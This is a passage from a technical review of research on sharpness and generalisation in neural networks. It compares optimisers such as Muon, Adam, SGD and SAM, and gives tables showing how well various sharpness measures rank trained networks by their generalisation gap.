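The fixed-rate comparison is less informative than the linear-decay one because its networks fit the training data to very different degrees. SGD classified only 87% of the training images correctly, while Muon classified at least 97% correctly. Cross-entropy curvature falls as a network becomes more confident, so Muon's better fit could by itself make its solutions look flatter. With linear decay, all the networks fit the training data almost perfectly, and Muon's solutions are the sharpest by the adaptive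 measure. Adam's solutions are the sharpest by raw λmax under both schedules.

At a fixed learning rate, sharper runs of the same optimiser had larger generalisation gaps, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 for λmax and 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness. The relationship did not hold across optimisers. Muon had the lowest adaptive sharpness but a gap of 7 to 8 points, compared with 4 for Adam. With linear learning-rate decay, Čović and colleagues did not find the correlation even within a single optimiser.

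### Muon above the stability threshold

In a separate experiment, Čović and colleagues tested whether Adam's stability limit also holds for Muon. They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers on a small subset of CIFAR-10, using the full batch and a squared-error loss. Muon's preconditioner for a layer is (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), where M is the momentum matrix, and unlike Adam's, it isn't diagonal. Adam's preconditioned λmax oscillated around its threshold, as expected. Muon's rose well above (2 + 2μ)/η, where μ is the momentum coefficient, but training did not diverge.

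Čović and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the top eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian, and that the top eigenvalue therefore overstates the curvature along the updates. Wang and colleagues found little curvature along Muon's steps, which is consistent with the conjecture, but their result is for the raw Hessian of a different network.

The fixed length of Muon's steps could also contribute. For a single weight w with the loss ½aw² and no momentum, Muon moves w by η against the sign of the gradient. The preconditioner is 1/|aw|, so the preconditioned curvature is a/|aw|, or 1/|w|. With η = 0.1, the threshold is 2/η = 20. At w = 0.02, the preconditioned curvature is 50, which is above the threshold. The next step takes w to −0.08, where the curvature is 12.5, and the following step returns it to 0.02. The weight keeps alternating between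 these two values without diverging, whatever the value of a. In this example, the preconditioned curvature exceeds the threshold only because w is close to the minimum.

### How the results can all be true

A solution can have high worst-case curvature even if the curvature along the steps that led there was low. In the ten-direction example, if the curvature in the steep direction is 300 on Muon's surface instead of 100, that surface is three times as sharp as gradient descent's by λmax and 2.8 times as sharp by the trace. But the curvature along Muon's step is 30.9, still well below the 50.5 along the gradient descent step. An optimiser that puts little of each step into steep directions may also stay stable at curvatures that would make gradient descent oscillate. Wang and colleagues tested only one part of this account, that Muon's advantage comes from the direction of its updates and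 not their length. Testing the rest would require measuring λmax and the curvature along the update at the same checkpoints.

The ModelNet40 and CIFAR-10 studies disagree about raw λmax in trained networks. Muon's λmax is 5 to 22 times Adam's on ModelNet40, but between an eighth and a half of Adam's on CIFAR-10. Weight sizes are a plausible cause, because rescaling the weights can change λmax without changing the function. The two versions of Muon on CIFAR-10 provide some evidence for this. With linear decay, λmax is 45 for normalised Muon and 13 for decoupled Muon, but their adaptive sharpness is almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.70. Most of the difference in λmax therefore probably comes from the scale of the weights. The same may be true of Muon and Adam on ModelNet40, but that is conjecture. Stupariu and Manolache cite the rescaling objection as a caution, but their comparison uses the raw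 Hessian. Measuring adaptive sharpness on their checkpoints would test the conjecture.

The ranking of Muon and Adam could also depend on when sharpness is measured. Wang and colleagues compared the optimisers throughout training, while the other two studies compared trained networks. In the full-batch runs of Čović and colleagues, Muon's raw λmax rose until the loss had converged and then dropped rapidly, while Adam's levelled off.

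Another untested possibility is that λmax partly reflects weights that Muon does not train. In Wang and colleagues' language model, Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer in both runs. Meterez and colleagues found that the steepest directions of a language model lie mostly in the output layer. If that is also true of Wang and colleagues' model, λmax could be high in the Muon run because of weights that only Adam updates.

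### Adding SAM to Muon

Adding SAM's perturbation to Muon tests whether Muon benefits from a push towards flat solutions. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) tried two versions of the perturbation. The Euclidean version is SAM's usual step along the gradient. The spectral version sets all the singular values of each layer's gradient to the radius ρ, much as Muon equalises those of its momentum. The table gives validation accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three seeds.

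| Perturbation | Vision transformer, AdamW (%) | Vision transformer, Muon (%) | ResNet-50, SGD (%) | ResNet-50, Muon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.26 | 74.95 | 77.35 | 77.05 |
| Euclidean | 79.17 | 79.97 | 77.99 | 77.84 |
| Spectral | 78.71 | 80.23 | 77.77 | 78.55 |

Both perturbations help every optimiser, and the spectral one helps Muon most. Giving each layer its own Euclidean radius did not reproduce the gain, bringing Muon to only 77.49% on the ResNet-50. The gain therefore comes from the spectral shape of the perturbation, not from the separate radius for each layer.

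Zhong and colleagues then measured sharpness on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. They used gradient ascent from three random starts to search for the largest rise in loss, first within a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and separately within a spectral-norm radius of 0.018 per layer. Larger perturbations during training generally lowered both kinds of sharpness and the generalisation gap. But among networks with the same gap, those trained with the spectral perturbation were almost always sharper by both measures, including the spectral sharpness that their training penalised. As with Muon and Adam, the sharper network did not generalise worse.

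Results for language models are less consistent. In *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026) report that adding a SAM step improved Muon on three image datasets and on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Their best version perturbs the weights along Muon's momentum, which avoids the extra gradient computation. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found no such gain when they continued training a GPT-2 of the same size from its published weights. Versions of SAM with two gradients per step reached slightly worse perplexity than plain Muon, 24.55 against 24.41, and took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long. A version that reuses the previous gradient matched Muon and took 3% longer.

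Geetika and colleagues also rounded the trained models' weights to 4 bits, which works as a practical test of flatness because rounding moves every weight a little. The perplexities imply the following increases in loss:

| Optimiser | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Pythia, 70 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| AdamW | 0.035 | 0.105 |
| SGD | 0.044 | 0.135 |

By this test, Muon's solutions are about as flat as AdamW's, and both are flatter than SGD's. All the runs started from the same published weights and lasted at most 1,500 steps, so differences between optimisers had little time to develop. The rounding method also uses sample text to limit the damage, so it isn't a random perturbation. On the Pythia model, the best combination of SAM and Muon reduced the rise in perplexity after rounding from 10.96% to 10.20%. On GPT-2, perplexity after rounding was between 23.85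 and 23.87 with or without SAM.

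## Which measures track generalisation

The flat minima hypothesis predicts that, among networks that fit their training data about equally well, the flatter ones do better on new data. Researchers test it by training many networks under different settings and checking whether a sharpness measure ranks them in the same order as their test results. The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks:

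τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs ordered wrongly)

A measure that orders pairs at random gets half of them wrong and scores 0. A score of 0.4 means 30% are wrong, and a negative score means the sharper network usually generalises better.

Some studies compare sharpness with test error (the share of wrong answers), and others compare it with the generalisation gap (usually test loss minus training loss). The gap can grow while test error stays the same, for example when a network becomes more confident but makes the same mistakes.

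### Early evidence from small image networks

The largest early study is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on small image datasets and scored more than 40 measures. Two of these combined sharpness with the size of the weights, as the PAC-Bayes bounds suggest. Cheng and colleagues cite correlations of 0.360 for the version with average sharpness and 0.398 for the version with worst-case sharpness, which means about 32% and 30% of pairs were ordered wrongly. Removing the weight norm hardly changed the correlation.

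Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation. Both readings may be fair, because the study scored many versions of sharpness. They also cite an argument by Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) that the protocol can hide a measure's failures. A measure can score well on average and still fail completely for one kind of change in the training settings.

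### Lowering λmax without improving accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, changed one part of training at a time and measured how λmax and test accuracy changed. They trained a VGG-11 image network on CIFAR-10, mostly without batch normalisation, with batches of 100 or 5,000 images. In the learning-rate and SAM experiments, they stopped each run at 99% training accuracy.

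| Change | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | falls | stays the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | falls | rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | falls | does not improve, and can drop |
| Very strong dropout (switching off random units) | falls | falls |
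| Batch normalisation, large batches | no consistent fall | rises at large learning rates |

The two rows with batches of 100 support the flat minima hypothesis, and the others show its limits. With batches of 5,000, λmax settled near 2/η, as the edge of stability predicts. The learning rate therefore determined λmax, but beyond some point it no longer affected accuracy.

The batch-normalisation row is the weakest evidence, because the raw λmax of a normalised layer depends on the size of its weights. Kaur and colleagues also note that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the Hessian trace.

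### Adaptive sharpness on larger networks

Raw sharpness may fail to track generalisation because it depends on the scale of the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore tested adaptive sharpness, which adjusts for that scale, in average-case and worst-case forms on much larger networks. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well, though some sharp networks may too. None of their experiments supported either hypothesis.

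The first experiment used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised logits, worst-case sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but there was no corresponding gap in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

Another comparison covered 72 image classifiers, consisting of the pretrained CLIP model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the best classifiers on ordinary ImageNet test images. On shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renderings of the same objects, sharper classifiers consistently did better. The learning rate may explain this, because small learning rates produced sharper classifiers but also preserved more of CLIP's original features,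 which came from a far larger dataset and worked better on unfamiliar images.

The third test used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task with different random seeds. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test data but very differently on sentences designed to expose reliance on shortcuts. On one group of these sentences, the error ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with worst-case sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

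To find out whether large datasets, transformers or unfinished training caused these failures, they trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation for worst-case adaptive sharpness was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the logits. For the transformers it was −0.68 without logit normalisation. Sharpness fell as the learning rate rose in both architectures, so it can predict generalisation only where a larger learning rate improves it.

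### Sharpness measures on their own

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested four sharpness measures, all rescaled by weight size, on networks trained on small image datasets. The measures were the ordinary trace, λmax, and a finite-scale version of each that uses actual loss increases at a noise level of σ = 0.5. For each of twelve combinations of dataset, architecture and optimiser, they trained at least 48 networks, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept the 455 of 590 networks that had a training loss of at most 0.01.

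The table gives the percentage of pairs that each measure orders wrongly by generalisation gap. The function norm in the last column is the overall size of the network's logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. It is not a sharpness measure.

| Network | Trace | λmax | Finite-scale trace | Finite-scale λmax | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 55.4 | 57.2 | 13.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 |
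| VGG13, SGD | 63.3 | 63.6 | 21.2 | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-18 without batch norm, SGD | 63.4 | 59.5 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 16.2 |
| VGG13 without batch norm, SGD | 56.8 | 55.6 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 13.1 |
| WideResNet, SGD | 46.0 | 42.0 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| WideResNet without batch norm, SGD | 58.1 | 59.5 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 78.4 | 78.9 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 19.7 |
| VGG13, AdamW | 55.5 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 12.6 |
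| ResNet-18 without batch norm, AdamW | 78.3 | 74.8 | 14.8 | 31.3 | 13.8 |
| VGG13 without batch norm, AdamW | 61.7 | 63.4 | 20.1 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 84.8 | 77.3 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 12.0 |
| Vision transformer without layer norm, AdamW | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 17.2 |

The ordinary trace and λmax do worse than chance in ten of the twelve settings. For the vision transformer, the trace ranks 84.8% of pairs in the wrong order, equivalent to a τ of −0.70. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar τ of −0.68 for their transformers.

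Confidence may explain why sharpness so often ranks networks in the reverse order. Lowering the training loss from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature about tenfold, so the more confident network looks much flatter. It also has a higher loss on each test example it gets wrong, which widens the generalisation gap. This explanation is untested, but it fits the success of the finite-scale measures, since a large perturbation moves the network out of the region where high confidence makes the loss flat.

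The finite-scale trace does better than chance in all twelve settings, but a sharpness measure is the best single predictor only for the WideResNet with batch normalisation. Elsewhere the best predictor is a measure of the size of the weights or outputs, most often the function norm. The function norm has an advantage here because larger logits directly raise the test loss on misclassified examples. It might predict test error less well.

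### Sharpness paired with complexity

Cheng and colleagues were mainly interested in pairs of measures. They suspected that Jiang and colleagues had lost information by forcing sharpness and network complexity into one formula, so they combined each of their four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures:

- the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector
- the function norm
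- the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and takes the root of the sum of the squared products
- the product of the layers' largest singular values

To avoid choosing a formula that combines sharpness and complexity, the method compares two networks only when one is lower on both measures. The pair counts as a contradiction if that network has the larger generalisation gap. Suppose networks A, B and C have sharpness 1, 2 and 3, complexity 1, 2 and 1.5, and gaps of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. A is lower than B and C on both measures and has the smallest gap, so neither comparison is a contradiction. B is flatter than C but more complex, so the method skips that comparison. The contradiction rate is zero, although sharpness alone orders B and C wrongly.

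Skipping the comparisons on which two measures disagree makes the error rates for pairs of measures look better than those for single measures. If two measures each get 20% of comparisons wrong and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of comparisons and get only 6% of those wrong. The best combinations do better than independence would predict. For VGG13 trained with SGD, the finite-scale trace alone gets 21.2% of comparisons wrong and the function norm alone gets 24.1% wrong. If their errors were independent, the contradiction rate would be 7.9%, but it was 2.8%.

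The next table gives the contradiction rates, in per cent, when the complexity measure is the parameter norm.

| Network | Trace | λmax | Finite-scale trace | Finite-scale λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| VGG13, SGD | 13.4 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| ResNet-18 without batch norm, SGD | 49.5 | 33.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| VGG13 without batch norm, SGD | 61.0 | 59.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
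| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| WideResNet without batch norm, SGD | 51.0 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9 | 30.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| VGG13, AdamW | 8.8 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-18 without batch norm, AdamW | 42.5 | 36.7 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| VGG13 without batch norm, AdamW | 17.0 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Vision transformer without layer norm, AdamW | 24.5 | 17.9 | 39.5 | 20.2 |

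VGG13 without batch normalisation, trained with SGD, shows the effect of scale most clearly. The trace gets 61.0% of pairs wrong and λmax 59.0%, but their finite-scale versions get only 3.0% and 5.6% wrong. The parameter norm contributes little to this result. By itself it gets 46.7% of pairs wrong, and it has a negative coefficient in a linear fit of the generalisation gap to the finite-scale trace and the parameter norm, which counts against a pair of measures by the criteria of Cheng and colleagues.

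The choice between the trace and λmax matters in some settings. For the vision transformer trained with AdamW, λmax has a contradiction rate of 18.3%, against 39.8% for the trace. The finite-scale measures have even lower rates, and among them the trace has a lower rate than λmax. Without layer normalisation, however, the finite-scale trace has the highest rate of the four measures, at 39.5%.

Sharpness measures give steadier results when paired with the function norm. Pairing the finite-scale trace with the function norm keeps contradictions below 10% in ten of the twelve settings. The path norm and the product of singular values are less reliable.

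No pair of measures explains generalisation in the WideResNet without batch normalisation. The best of the sixteen pairs has a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the function norm alone at 29.1%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining this network requires better measurements or a third factor. Each setting has only 24 to 58 networks, so differences of a few percentage points between measures mean little.

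### Trace or λmax

Researchers disagree about which of the two Hessian measures matters more for generalisation. *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) defines flat minima by the trace. It cites proofs that, in certain problems of recovering a matrix from partial measurements, the minima with the lowest trace are the true solutions, and an experiment in which the trace predicted a language model's later performance better than the model's pretraining loss did. It rejects λmax, citing Kaur and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues for its limited correlation with generalisation.

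Neither paper gives a reason to prefer the trace. Kaur and colleagues did not test it, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that average-case sharpness, which approaches the rescaled trace at small radii, did not predict generalisation more consistently than worst-case sharpness.

Omae and colleagues argue the opposite, calling reducing λmax "a more pivotal factor" in improving generalisation than reducing the trace. As evidence they cite an algorithm that penalises λmax during training, but they don't compare the two measures. Earlier studies provide better support because, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, they mostly found that worst-case sharpness correlates better with generalisation than average-case sharpness does.

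Even if penalising a sharpness measure improved test results, that would not settle whether the measure tracks generalisation. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a quantity that helps when training reduces it from one that ranks finished networks correctly. Weight decay often improves test results by shrinking the weights, but rescaling can change a finished network's weight norm without changing its predictions.

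Their single-measure results are the most direct comparison available. Among the ordinary measures, λmax misorders fewer pairs than the trace in six of the twelve settings and more in five, with one tie. Both mostly do worse than chance. Among the finite-scale measures, the trace does better in ten of the twelve settings, by as much as 29 percentage points for the vision transformer.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give a reason to expect no universal winner. In a simple model, the weight on input i is a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness at a minimum is the sum of the absolute values of the βᵢ, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Compare two solutions with four inputs:

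| Solution β | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The first solution is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. Solutions like the first tend to generalise better when only one input matters, and solutions like the second tend to do so when all inputs matter equally. Which measure tracks generalisation better therefore depends on the data. In an experiment with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant, the rescaled trace had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while λmax could move in the opposite direction to the trace.

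### SGD and AdamW on the same network

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) compares SGD and AdamW directly. Its 84 networks all started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds. The sharpness measure covers only the final layer. For one image it is

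‖φ‖² Σₜ ‖kₜ‖² pₜ(1 − pₜ)

where φ is the image's average feature vector, kₜ holds the weights for class t, and pₜ is the predicted probability of that class. Because the formula is exact, it needs no random probes.

SGD with momentum reached flatter solutions and smaller generalisation gaps than AdamW at every learning rate. AdamW's solutions were especially sharp at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01, which are high for AdamW, so the two optimisers were not equally well tuned at the same learning rate. Across all 84 networks, the Spearman rank correlation between sharpness and the gap was 0.76, but a linear fit explained only 34% of the variation in the gap.

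The link was much weaker on other architectures. The Spearman correlation was 0.443 for DenseNet-121 and 0.118 for VGG-16, where sharpness explained less than 1% of the variation. The paper describes the correlation as consistently positive across architectures, which is true but makes the VGG-16 result sound stronger than it is. The ResNet-18 correlation also pools networks from the two optimisers. Because AdamW's networks were sharper and performed worse, the difference between the optimisers could produce much of the correlation, even if sharpness predicted little among networks trained with the same optimiser.

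### Why a correlation within one optimiser may not carry over

When runs use the same optimiser, changing the learning rate or batch size affects both sharpness and generalisation, so the two often move together. This relationship can differ between optimisers. Adam, for example, stays stable at higher raw curvature than gradient descent does at the same learning rate, and it can reach the same function with weights of a different scale. A sharpness of 100 may therefore be high for SGD but low for Adam.

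Suppose that three SGD runs have sharpness 10, 20 and 40 and generalisation gaps of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, while three Adam runs have sharpness 100, 200 and 400 and gaps of 0.28, 0.33 and 0.38. Within each optimiser, the sharper run always has the larger gap. But in six of the nine pairs that compare SGD with Adam, the sharper run has the smaller gap.

Data augmentation produced this kind of reversal in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*. The study trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under each of four augmentation methods.

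| Augmentation | Average sharpness | Average gap | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 0.265 | 0.584 |
| Cropping and flipping | 4.33 | 0.179 | 0.691 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 0.194 | 0.725 |

Within each group, sharper networks had larger generalisation gaps, but the group trained without augmentation was the flattest and had by far the largest gap.

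Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, showed that changing the optimiser can break the correlation too. On simple image tasks, flatness tracked generalisation for plain SGD, but much less closely for some variants, including Adam and Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find wide valleys. They argue that generalisation depends on the total volume of weight space that gives the same function, measured as the probability that random initial weights compute it. A large volume is flatter on average but can contain sharp spots, so two optimisers can learn the same function yet stop at places with different sharpness. The logarithm of this probability predicted test error more reliably than flatness did, even when they changed the optimiser.

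In the optimiser comparisons by Shin and colleagues and by Čović and colleagues, too, the flatter solution did not always generalise better.

Cheng and colleagues pooled 309 SGD and AdamW networks from four architectures on CIFAR-10. About half of all the pairs compare an SGD network with an AdamW one. The ordinary trace ordered 67.5% of the pairs wrongly, the finite-scale trace 33.5% and the function norm 11.8%. Even if all the function norm's errors were in comparisons between the two optimisers, it would still order more than three quarters of those correctly. A linear combination of the finite-scale trace and the function norm explained 88% of the variation in the gap for the SGD networks alone, but 32% when the AdamW networks were added, so the same weights do not fit both optimisers.
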